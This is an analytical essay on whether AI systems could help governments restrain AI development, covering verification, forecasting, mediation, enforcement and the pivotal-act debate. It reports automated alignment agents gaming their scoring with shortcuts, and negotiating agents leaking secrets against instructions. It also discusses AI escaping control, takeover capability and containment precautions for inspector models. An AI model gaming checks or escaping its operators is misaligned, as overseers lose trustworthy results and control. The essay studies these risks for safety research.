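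*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a government could hide a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents under water, but only with great difficulty, because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance. A mine would be easier, and an ordinary industrial building easier still, since equipment could arrive in routine shipments and staff could come and go without arousing suspicion. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

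A more capable AI might help by combining weak clues. Data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, as Baker and colleagues point out, and the suppliers of those parts keep records. An AI that compared these records with permits, job advertisements and electricity use might find a site that no single source would reveal. This seems plausible, but neither the classifier nor Epoch's database demonstrates it.

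### Inspecting secrets and reporting a verdict

In Forethought's design, an AI auditor would answer one organisation's questions about another's data. It would ask for anything important that seemed to be missing, and report whether it thought it had proper access and whether anyone had tried to mislead it. To succeed, it must reach the right verdict, keep everything else secret, and recognise false or incomplete data.

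Weak models can struggle to keep secrets. In one bargaining experiment, *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), small OpenAI models that played sellers often revealed the lowest price they would accept, against their instructions. Larger and newer models may well do better, but the two sides don't have to rely on that. If an AI auditor can only answer yes or no to 20 agreed questions, it can reveal at most 20 bits of information, which is less than three typed characters. The parties would have to choose the questions carefully, because even a single yes can be sensitive, and make sure that the computer had no other way to send information out.

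Forethought thinks AI can already compare an institution's public claims with its internal records fairly reliably, but that AI would need to be substantially more capable if the institution were manipulating the data, perhaps with AI of its own. Its suggested first projects include building a system that tries to tell whether its surroundings are real or counterfeit, and testing AI tools on old cases where internal documents, such as the Enron emails, have since become public. The old cases would test judgement well but resistance to deception poorly, since Enron's employees were not writing to fool an AI.

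Fingerprinting the traffic on a data centre's cables can turn part of this relative requirement into a fixed one, because even a very capable forger cannot alter a file afterwards without the auditor noticing. The forger has to falsify the data before it crosses the cable, which means planning the deception in advance and running it continuously. But no amount of capability would help if the auditor were secretly loyal to one side.

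### Forecasting

Governments deciding whether to slow down AI development would want to know how soon AI will reach a dangerous capability and what their rivals will do. Forethought says that a forecasting system with a strong record could bring both sides' expectations closer together if both trusted it. The natural standard for such a system is the accuracy of the best human forecasters.

AI is now close to that standard. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a forecasting contest on Metaculus between ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). They had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. But a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

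Results from other contests are similar. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup by August 2026. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. Good Judgment, which represents superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024, so improving AI systems were being compared with a fixed human score. The institute acknowledges that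 its comparison becomes less reliable with time. The objection does not apply to the Metaculus contest, where people and bots competed in the same season.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a more important problem for using AI forecasters to support restraint. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market's current price. None of the 527 human and AI forecasters on the leaderboard by August 11, 2026 reliably beat the price they were given. Similarly, the system in an earlier report, *AIA Forecaster* (2025), matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but trailed the market on a harder set of questions.

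AI forecasting is already useful to officials who would find a good human forecaster useful, and premise 2 fails for that purpose. But a smarter model would not supply the information missing on the most secret questions, such as whether a rival has a covert project. Prediction markets are unlikely to offer a good price on such questions, and the answers may stay secret for years, so nobody could build up a record of accuracy on them.

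### Mediation and negotiation

Unlike a negotiator, who works for one side, a mediator helps both sides find a deal. A simple form of mediation is group facilitation, in which an AI interviews 3 to 300 people separately, maps their disagreements and proposes a statement they can accept. Forethought considers this fairly feasible and cites the Habermas Machine, a 2024 Google DeepMind system that did a version of it.

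Disputes are harder. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) asked 164 people to play an online seller whose customer, played by an AI, claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. Some pairs had a mediator based on GPT-5, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had none. Talks broke down in 47% of cases with the AI mediator, 58% with the human and 54% with none. These differences were not significant, and the experiment was too small to show whether the AI mediator reduced breakdowns. A rough calculation from its numbers gives a 95% interval of 30 percentage points fewer breakdowns to 8 points more with the AI mediator than with the human.

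Sellers' messages became less negative after the AI mediator stepped in. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides cared about different things, pairs with an AI mediator seemed to gain more in total, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Suggesting trade-offs is probably the most useful of these skills for talks on AI. One government might care most about the length of a pause and the other about access to chips, and a mediator who knew both priorities could propose an exchange. The mediator in the experiment knew them because the participants had ranked the issues in advance, but governments have reason to misstate their priorities, even to a neutral machine. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation,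 and either might value the good more, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator and hopes only to make this rare. A more capable mediator would face the same limit, though it might help by finding deals so good that neither side wants to risk losing them.

Capability clearly matters for negotiators. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over a supply contract in which only the buyer knew the state of demand. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time, but the weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for flagships. A calculator that checked each deal for losses could have caught those mistakes. The capability needed to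 negotiate looks like a fixed requirement that the better models of 2026 already meet, at least when someone can write the payoffs as a formula.

An AI that can close a deal may still get worse terms than a stronger AI would. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In parallel runs, the company secretly gave some employees Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model than the Claude Opus 4.5 that others had. Sellers with Opus got $2.68 more for the same item than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The employees with Haiku did not notice their disadvantage and rated their deals as fair as the others rated theirs.

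This could give governments a reason to want the best negotiator available, and so to keep improving it. However, the stronger model does not always win. When Liang and Xu paired flagship models from different companies, Alibaba's Qwen, though highly capable, kept only 27% of the gains as a seller. The patience assigned to each side in the agents' instructions explained 90% of the variation in how they divided the gains. Anthropic, by contrast, found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. The results may differ because Liang and Xu's agents were all told a numerical cost of delay, while Anthropic's had only a description of the style their owners wanted.

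AI negotiators can also concede too readily. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents based on GPT-4o earned about as much as people did but tended to make concessions to get their offers accepted. An opponent who knew this could exploit it. If both governments used the same AI mediator and kept human negotiators, neither would need a better model than the other.

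These experiments concern jerseys, supply contracts and household goods. A pause on AI differs because it has no agreed price, and a government negotiating one has factions that want different things. Forethought thinks that high-stakes automated negotiation needs more security than is possible today, and that an AI delegate might tell the people it represents what they want to hear. Existing AI can still help officials prepare, draft offers and look for trade-offs, as long as people decide what to accept.

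### Designing credible commitments

A deal also has to hold when the parties are tempted to break it. Carlsmith suggests that AI could design mechanisms that make promises more credible and easier to verify. One version, which Forethought calls "charter tech", is an AI that reads the proposed rules, predicts how the parties will behave under them, looks for ways to abuse them, and suggests safer wording. Another is an AI arbitrator that reads the agreement, gathers evidence from both sides, and releases or withholds money held in escrow.

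The arithmetic of escrow shows where AI would help most. Suppose that a cheat gains *G* if nobody detects the violation and loses a deposit *L* if somebody does. With a probability of detection *p*, cheating does not pay as long as

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

If the prize is worth $1 trillion and inspectors have an even chance of catching the cheat, the deposit must exceed $1 trillion. At 90% detection it must exceed about $111 billion, and at 99% about $10 billion. Better monitoring therefore strengthens a commitment more than cleverer drafting does. However, the formula assumes that AI supremacy has a monetary value, and a deposit of any size might fail to deter a government that expected to dominate its rivals permanently. The parties would also need the money to be held by someone who could resist pressure from both of them.

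There are designs for AI arbitration but few results. Forethought thinks existing models can do basic versions of most steps in arbitration but may lack the judgement for high stakes. They also struggle when digital evidence conflicts about what happened in the real world, and no one can yet show that they are as neutral as the full design requires. A party with its own advanced AI could search the draft agreement for loopholes, so the capability required of the arbitrator depends partly on how capable that party's AI is. But both sides can run that search before they sign, and afterwards the text stays the same unless they amend it.

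Forethought warns that stronger tools for making commitments could start a race to extort opponents with credible threats of harm, or lock in choices before humanity is wise enough to make them.

### Disabling a forbidden project

Premise 2 fits enforcement by cyberattack better than any other task. The attackers would have to break into the computers of people who expected an attack, stop the forbidden work without spreading damage to hospitals or power grids, and keep it stopped while the owners tried to recover. How capable the attackers' AI must be depends on the target's AI, which the target can use to find and repair weaknesses first.

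An AI that could break into a well-guarded data centre to stop a training run could also help a thief steal the models stored there. If it escaped its developers' control, it could use the same skill to take over computers for itself. The useful threshold for this task is therefore close to the danger threshold, and may be above it.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability, the same skill that might make such a model useful against a covert project. The company gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing to help them secure their own software. A June review by Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Mythos was also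 a frontier model, which is consistent with premise 2.

On June 9 Anthropic released another model of this class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A developer can therefore sell much of a frontier model's ability while limiting access to its dangerous capabilities. Such a release is little help to an enforcer, because those are the capabilities it wants.

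Carlsmith also wants AI to make the world's software more secure, so that rogue AI systems cannot spread through it. That would make cyberattacks on forbidden projects harder, because a covert project can install the same security fixes as everyone else. A government could keep some flaws secret so it could exploit them, but hospitals, banks and its own laboratories would then remain exposed.

Enforcement can work without breaking into a project's systems. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the operator of a data centre under inspection can cut power to every chip from a single point. Suppliers can refuse to deliver chips and spare parts to a country that breaks the agreement. Even sabotage can be done without advanced AI, as Stuxnet was. Enforcement requires a frontier model only when a project refuses inspection, already has its chips, and defends itself with AI of similar strength.

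## Whether restraint tasks need less capability than alignment research

AI companies already plan to use AI for alignment research, so it is natural to compare restraint tasks with that research. If AI becomes useful for restraint first, it could help governments give alignment researchers, whether human or AI, more time. If it becomes useful for restraint only later, that extra time will have to come from another source. Carlsmith suggests that coordination "maybe" needs less capability than alignment research, but he gives no argument for this.

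Whether restraint tasks need less capability depends on how much help the AI is expected to give. AI already does small jobs in alignment research, such as reading a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating on a task. At the other extreme, Carlsmith's essay on automating the field describes an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI that performs every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. It is fairer to compare tasks at the same level, whether routine or expert, because restraint would look easy if an AI that can summarise a treaty were compared with one that could replace a whole field.

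### How the two kinds of work differ

Alignment research depends on new ideas because nobody yet knows how to supervise an AI that is much smarter than its supervisors. Most restraint work follows established procedures. For example, comparing chip sales with declared data centres is bookkeeping. New ideas matter more when engineers have to invent something, such as a monitoring device that a hostile government cannot fool.

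Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. What he calls "number go up" work has a score, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Ordinary science may have no single score, but experiments eventually settle many arguments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and certain kinds of political debate, people can only think about a claim and argue over it. Alignment research includes all three kinds, and Carlsmith worries most about automating the conceptual part. Restraint tasks cover the same range. For example, researchers can score an AI on finding known data centres in satellite images, but they can't run an experiment to find out whether a two-year pause would make a rival government more hostile.

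The tasks also differ in length. An inspector needs minutes to investigate a suspicious record, whereas an alignment project can take months, with each experiment depending on the last. A treaty can take years, although officials spend much of that time waiting for one another.

Alignment research is much closer than most restraint work to the research that makes AI more capable. Both kinds of research involve training models, running experiments and interpreting the results, and Carlsmith points out that both need ways of judging AI work that humans cannot easily check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the automated AI researcher the company is trying to build could also do alignment research. An AI that proposes trade-offs to negotiators needs almost none of these research skills. An inspector model needs some, since it has to understand the research it reads.

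Restraint tasks depend more on human decisions than alignment research does. A limit on AI development does not exist until a company or government accepts it. Whether an alignment technique works does not depend on political leaders' opinions of it, although a company still has to choose to use it.

### Why restraint might need less

Much restraint work is repetitive, and people can check the results and tolerate a fair number of mistakes. An inspector loses a few minutes to a false alarm, and a whistleblower or a chip count may reveal a violation that the AI missed. An undetected mistake in alignment research could do more lasting harm, because developers might use a flawed method to train one model after another.

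Results from OpenAI suggest that monitoring AI research takes less skill than doing it. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Checking a training run for problems is close to what an inspector model would do. The comparison is imperfect because the problems in OpenAI's runs were presumably accidental, while a cheating laboratory would hide its violations.

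AI systems can also help with restraint by producing many suggestions of modest quality. A negotiator can ask for 20 possible compromises, reject 19 and still benefit from the remaining one. Some alignment research can benefit in the same way, but only where somebody can recognise a good idea without spending months testing it.

### Why it might need as much, or need something else

A laboratory that hides its work from treaty inspectors will change its methods once it learns what they look for, and the inspectors cannot avoid this problem by working only with honest governments. Alignment researchers face a similar problem if a model tries to deceive them, but Carlsmith thinks they can make considerable progress with models that don't.

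Developers who train a model by trial and error want thousands of scored attempts, but success at restraint tasks is hard to measure. If an inspector model flags nothing for a year, the laboratory may be honest or may be hiding violations well. Diplomacy offers even less feedback. Washington and Moscow have signed fewer than a dozen major treaties limiting their nuclear arsenals, and none limiting AI development. Carlsmith expects a shortage of examples to slow the automation of alignment research, which is a young field. The shortage is worse for negotiating limits on AI development, which has no examples.

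He is somewhat reassured that companies want AI that can do biology, engineering and business strategy, so they will work on the problem of checking difficult research whether or not they care about alignment. This commercial incentive only partly applies to restraint tasks. Businesses will pay for better negotiators and fraud detectors, but few customers want an AI that can tell whether a government is concealing a training run.

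A more basic objection, from Carlsmith's March 2026 essay, is that restraint is especially political. He calls widespread political will "the first and most central bottleneck". A million AI workers could test many alignment techniques or draft many treaties, but the same few leaders would still have to choose a treaty, sign it and persuade their legislatures to ratify it.

This argument implies that beyond some point, neither more capability nor more labour helps restraint much, not that restraint needs a more capable AI. Carlsmith illustrates what political will can achieve with an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, the Allies' mobilisation of 60 to 80 million personnel in the Second World War. He expects attitudes to AI to change as the technology transforms people's lives and evidence of danger accumulates. If people are persuaded mainly by events, AI labour is most useful for having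 workable proposals ready when leaders start to want them.

The contrast with alignment research is one of degree, though. Carlsmith also fears that companies will not devote enough money, staff and computing power to AI-assisted safety work, which is a political problem within a company. Political will also depends partly on technology, since better evidence of a rival's restraint can make a government more willing to hold back. Carlsmith therefore still thinks AI labour might play an important role, and calls it at least "a source of variance".

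### What AI has done in alignment research

The best evidence on automated alignment research comes from an experiment at Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which researchers must train a strong model using labels from a weaker model that is often wrong. The weak model stands in for humans who will one day have to supervise AI smarter than themselves.

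The score is the share of the performance gap recovered. If *W* is the weak model's accuracy, *S* is the accuracy of the strong model when it trains on correct labels, and *P* is its accuracy under the new method, then

score = (*P* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*)

With a weak model at 60% and a ceiling of 80%, for example, a method that reached 75% would score 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23 on a task that involved predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 within five days, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000. The agents did much better when each began with a different research direction, because otherwise they soon settled on a few familiar approaches.

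The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked on mathematics and not on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that this was because they set up the trial badly, rather than because the method is useless at scale.

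The agents also cheated. On the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could score well without using the weak model. On the coding problems, they grouped solutions by the AI that had written them and worked out which groups tended to be right. The researchers had tried to remove such shortcuts beforehand. Limiting how often agents could submit answers for scoring stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

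Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical for problems with a clear score, and that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing good tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where models a year earlier were clearly below it.

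AI can therefore do the "number go up" part of alignment research well, where progress is measured by a score. This weakens the case that restraint needs less capability, because existing AI can already do a good deal of alignment research. The result also suggests that AI might help with part of an inspector's job if that part were turned into a scored problem, for example by having agents compete to catch violations planted in realistic records. The agents would probably look for shortcuts in those records too.

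### What time horizons measure

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured in hours of skilled human work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

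The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could become anything from about 12 to about 62 hours.

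Even an exact time horizon for software would be a poor guide to an AI's ability in diplomacy. Horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude, according to a January note by METR (2026). They are fairly similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. These differences arise partly because an AI can be good at reasoning and bad at seeing. Diplomacy may also depend on abilities that no software test measures, such as judging whether a minister is bluffing.

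METR's tasks are also well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, unlike much of the work people do, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Checking matters so much because it lets people discard failed attempts and try again. Suppose that a model succeeds half the time and that its attempts are independent. A programmer who runs it five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one working program, and an automatic test can identify it. Five draft treaties would be just as likely to include a good one, but no test could identify it. Negotiators also can't retry as freely, because the other side remembers their earlier offers.

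The difficulty of diplomacy does not come from its length, either. Two delegations may take a year to reach an agreement because each has to consult its own government, wait for an election, or find out whether the other will keep a small promise before risking a larger one. An AI that could work without a break for a year would not shorten these delays. Comparing an AI's time horizon with the length of a negotiation can also understate the AI's usefulness, since an AI with a short horizon could still be very useful to a delegation that needs hundreds of brief legal notes.

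Real work inside AI companies is also messier than METR's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with those the companies recorded in-house. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. One extrapolation for the best model on September 1 gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

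Udinmwen reports a seemingly much better result, with OpenAI's agents completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The two findings are compatible, because a model that succeeds about half the time on tasks of a few hours may reach 80% only on much shorter ones. Some of the tasks staff assign may also be impossible, which would lower the measured reliability. The 80% figure is often more relevant to restraint, because an AI that is right half the time is useful for suggesting places to look but not for certifying that a government has kept its commitments.

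METR's trend is a reasonable guide for restraint tasks that resemble programming, such as searching logs, writing software for monitoring devices and finding security flaws.

### If automated research comes first

Even if restraint needs less capability than alignment research, the difference may not last long enough to matter. A little arithmetic makes this concrete. Suppose that alignment research requires an AI to handle tasks *k* times as long as a restraint task does, and that horizons double every *h* months. AI then becomes useful for restraint earlier by

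*h* × log₂(*k*)

months. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, a tenfold difference in length is worth about 12 months. If automated research made progress twice as fast, it would be worth 6, and if progress were ten times as fast, about five weeks. New START took roughly a year to negotiate and another ten months to enter into force.

The formula treats length as the only difference between the tasks, which is certainly wrong, but it shows why Carlsmith worries about "uneven capability arrival", in which AI automates capabilities research well before it can help with safety. Horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, which would put them 19 to 24 months behind at the current pace. If diplomacy lags by a similar amount, AI will automate AI research well before it can do diplomacy.

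Automation of AI research is already well advanced. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, Kahn (2026) reports that the company's agents do three days of work for every day its researchers do. People still set priorities and judge results, and OpenAI does not expect overall progress to speed up as much as that figure might suggest.

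Newer models keep adding to the effect. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind Anthropic's alignment agents. Everyone had eight hours to make a training script run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with one task, but it was an AI research task.

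Less is public about Anthropic. METR had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. According to Newsroom America, the assessment found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR and Anthropic researchers are both significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

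Alignment research is less likely than diplomacy to be automated well after capabilities research, because an AI that can automate capabilities research can probably do the experimental part of alignment research too. The conceptual part might still come later. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental part first and using it to find better ways to check the conceptual part. That plan takes time, so it depends on restraint that may have to begin without much AI help.

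If an early pause succeeds in holding AI at a level that is good enough for inspecting laboratories but not for alignment research, the AI systems that were supposed to use the extra time for alignment research will not exist. For this reason, Carlsmith sees a case for saving a limited supply of restraint until AI can contribute a great deal to safety. He doesn't find it decisive, because early efforts might make later ones easier by building institutions and giving governments practice in working together.

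### The answer for each task

Whether a restraint task needs less capability than alignment research depends on the task. The table compares each task with expert alignment research, except where it names routine or experimental work.

| Restraint task | Capability needed | What else limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting honest laboratory records | Less | Staff to review what the AI flags |
| Searching images and trade records for data centres | Less | What the images and records contain |
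| Forecasting | Less | Secret information and a lack of past cases |
| Drafting agreements and suggesting trade-offs | Less | Governments that misstate their priorities |
| Inventing new verification methods | About as much as experimental alignment research | Time to build and test hardware |
| Catching well-disguised violations | Possibly as much, and rising with the cheat's own AI | Access to staff and computers |
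| Telling permitted research from forbidden research | About as much | Disagreement about where the line is |
| Disabling a defended project by cyberattack | As much or more, but in different skills | The danger of escalation |
| Getting governments to accept limits and punish violations | Probably not the main constraint | Political will |

Carlsmith's "maybe" is most convincing for the first four tasks, which mostly involve helping people work faster. It is least convincing for the task of separating alignment research from capabilities work during a long pause.

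Weak-to-strong supervision illustrates the difficulty. Wen and colleagues study it as a way for humans to control smarter AI, but a method that trains a strong model well from poor labels could also help a company build a more capable one. An inspector model would find no lies or mislabelled experiments in the agents' logs. To decide whether the agreement allowed the work, it would have to predict what else the method could do, which would require understanding the research about as well as the agents that did it.

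## Whether an AI can be useful enough and still safe

An AI that understands AI research well enough to police it could probably do that research too, including research that makes AI more powerful. This is a case of an older, broader objection that any AI capable of stopping people from building dangerous AI would itself be dangerous.

### The argument that weak AI cannot be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made this argument in 2022 in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. By a "pivotal act" he means an action big enough to keep everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He offers it only as a rough measure of the power such an act would take, not as a recommendation. A "pivotal weak act" would be one an AI could carry out while still too weak to do serious harm. Yudkowsky writes that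 nobody has named one because none exists.

Andrew Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, quotes the core argument. Developers of powerful AI do not want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the people who want to stop them, so those people can't solve the problem today. An AI that could help them would have to do things they could not have worked out themselves. An AI with that much power over the world is safe only if it chooses not to misuse the power. Gentler uses of AI would leave someone free to keep developing it. Yudkowsky's example is having GPT-4 post well-informed arguments on Twitter, which he thinks would be nice but would not keep Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

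Yudkowsky concludes that an AI capable enough to do a useful task would also be capable enough to be dangerous. Carlsmith quotes him as willing to accept a powerful AI that completed such a task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so his conclusion does not depend on demanding perfect safety.

The argument depends on three claims: a single act has to be enough, people cannot already do what is needed, and an AI with the power to do it could also cause a catastrophe.

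### Whether a single act has to be enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied within weeks. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano 2022) calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided, because AI can greatly reduce the danger without any decisive step. It can speed up alignment research and produce convincing demonstrations of the risk. It can also use up what he calls "free energy", the easy opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For instance, a rogue AI would find it harder to make money quickly in markets where well-behaved AI systems already compete. Carlsmith calls this kind of accumulation of smaller steps a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

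Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 50% chance of building a catastrophic AI within a certain period, and that chip counts, inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and better protection against theft each halve that chance. Together they reduce it to about 3%, though no single measure is decisive.

Suppose there are 20 such developers. Without the measures, at least one is almost certain to succeed. With them, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 47%. Two more measures of the same strength would reduce it to 15%. Modest measures can reduce the risk substantially when combined, but Yudkowsky's worry about the last determined developer still applies, because one success among the 20 is enough for disaster.

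The calculation also assumes that the measures work independently, but a covert project that has hidden its chips may escape several of them at once. The calculation also covers only one period. Yudkowsky expects that five more developers will be able to destroy the world two years after the first, and that weaker and weaker developers will follow as algorithms improve. However, the number of developers could be far below 20 while AI depends on huge quantities of chips from a few suppliers.

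A covert project with little computing power may need years to catch up, so restraint could delay even a determined developer. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks the first few years of a pause would be the most valuable for alignment research. Restraint would then have to hold back even the last developer only until someone had learned to make powerful AI safe and could use it for protection. If alignment takes many decades, as Yudkowsky fears it might, a few years would not be enough and his objection would stand.

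### Whether people could already do it

Yudkowsky argues that either people can stop dangerous AI now, in which case they don't need AI, or they need an AI that can do what they cannot. This leaves out work that people know how to do but can't afford. For instance, a model that sorts a laboratory's records would be useful if it were cheaper than an inspector, even if it were no cleverer.

What people can do also depends on who they are. One company cannot shut down its competitors, but a government can, and governments acting together could close chip factories. Christiano points out that in many of the acts Yudkowsky discusses, a company gains overwhelming power and then uses it for a fairly limited policy, such as restricting access to powerful computers. The same power would let the company dictate a new world order, and states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano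 argues that one would have to be extremely confident about the details of the politics to prefer this route to ordinary political influence. He accepts that restrictions on AI would be an unusual political success by historical standards, but thinks their probability is much higher than the chance of survival Yudkowsky gives humanity.

Christiano does agree with Yudkowsky, though, that a decision not to build powerful AI would need international cooperation of a kind that has often failed, even when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was weaker. He expects no strong consensus about the danger until AI systems already pose a meaningful risk of extinction each year. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge, and he lowered that estimate after seeing the response to COVID.

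MIRI has since put much of its effort into the political route, and the chip counts and inspections in its draft treaty do not require a better AI. So people could probably do much of what is needed if their governments wanted to, but they may not always be able to. *The Closing Window* (2026), also from MIRI, examines developments that could make restraint harder later, even for governments that want it.

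### Whether the power to help is the power to harm

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that it is unsafe for any one company, government or AI to try to change the world's course in a single act. He proposes a "pivotal process" instead, in which many institutions each carry out part of the change. In his example, an "AI immune system", the internet would be far more secure, and a network of devices would be ready to fire electromagnetic pulses to burn out any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. One state might design the devices, and others might install them on their own territory. Critch thinks this would be safer than a single act because the world would change piece by piece, and easier, partly because a company that planned to stop its rivals by force would frighten them. He does not say that humanity will manage it, and he admits that the example needs many more details to be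 adequate.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the plan sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another reader pointed out that a device able to destroy electronics at a distance is in effect a missile, so a false alarm would mean a missile strike, possibly by one nuclear power on another. A third doubted that the monitors could be secure. To recognise a rogue AI, they would have to take in large amounts of untrusted data and run complicated, regularly updated software, and hackers break into systems like that.

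These objections are strong against the immune system but weaker against dividing up the work of restraint, because most of the force can come from governments that already have it. If an AI compares chip sales with declared data centres and finds chips unaccounted for, police or inspectors visit the last known owner. The AI supplies information and cannot coerce anyone. Dividing the work does not make every part safe, however, because an AI that disables defended data centres has to be powerful itself, whichever institution operates it.

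Yudkowsky also argues that abilities generalise, so an AI that has learned to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. This argument applies to the information-gathering jobs too. It is a weak objection to a program that recognises cooling towers in satellite images, but a stronger one to an inspector model, because an AI that can see through an elaborate deception has learned a lot about how to construct one. Its operators could still keep it off the internet, erase its memory after each inspection and restrict its output to a few agreed answers. These precautions raise the level of capability at which that AI becomes dangerous, though a sufficiently capable system might find a way around them.

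### The sweet spot

If AI becomes useful at a lower level of capability than it becomes dangerous, there is a range in which it can help without being able to take over. Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is a demanding version of this range. Frontier AI must be able to radically improve safety research, risk evaluation or restraint, if people can get it to do the work. Given the precautions in place, any attempt it made to disempower humanity must also have no more than a trivial chance of success.

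The second condition concerns what the AI can do, regardless of its goals. An AI in the sweet spot could have terrible goals but would be unable to act on them. Beyond the sweet spot is what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower humanity and people rely on it choosing not to. He thinks people could still use AI there if alignment research had made enough progress. The danger within the zone would increase as AI gained more and easier routes to power, and as those routes required fewer AI systems to cooperate.

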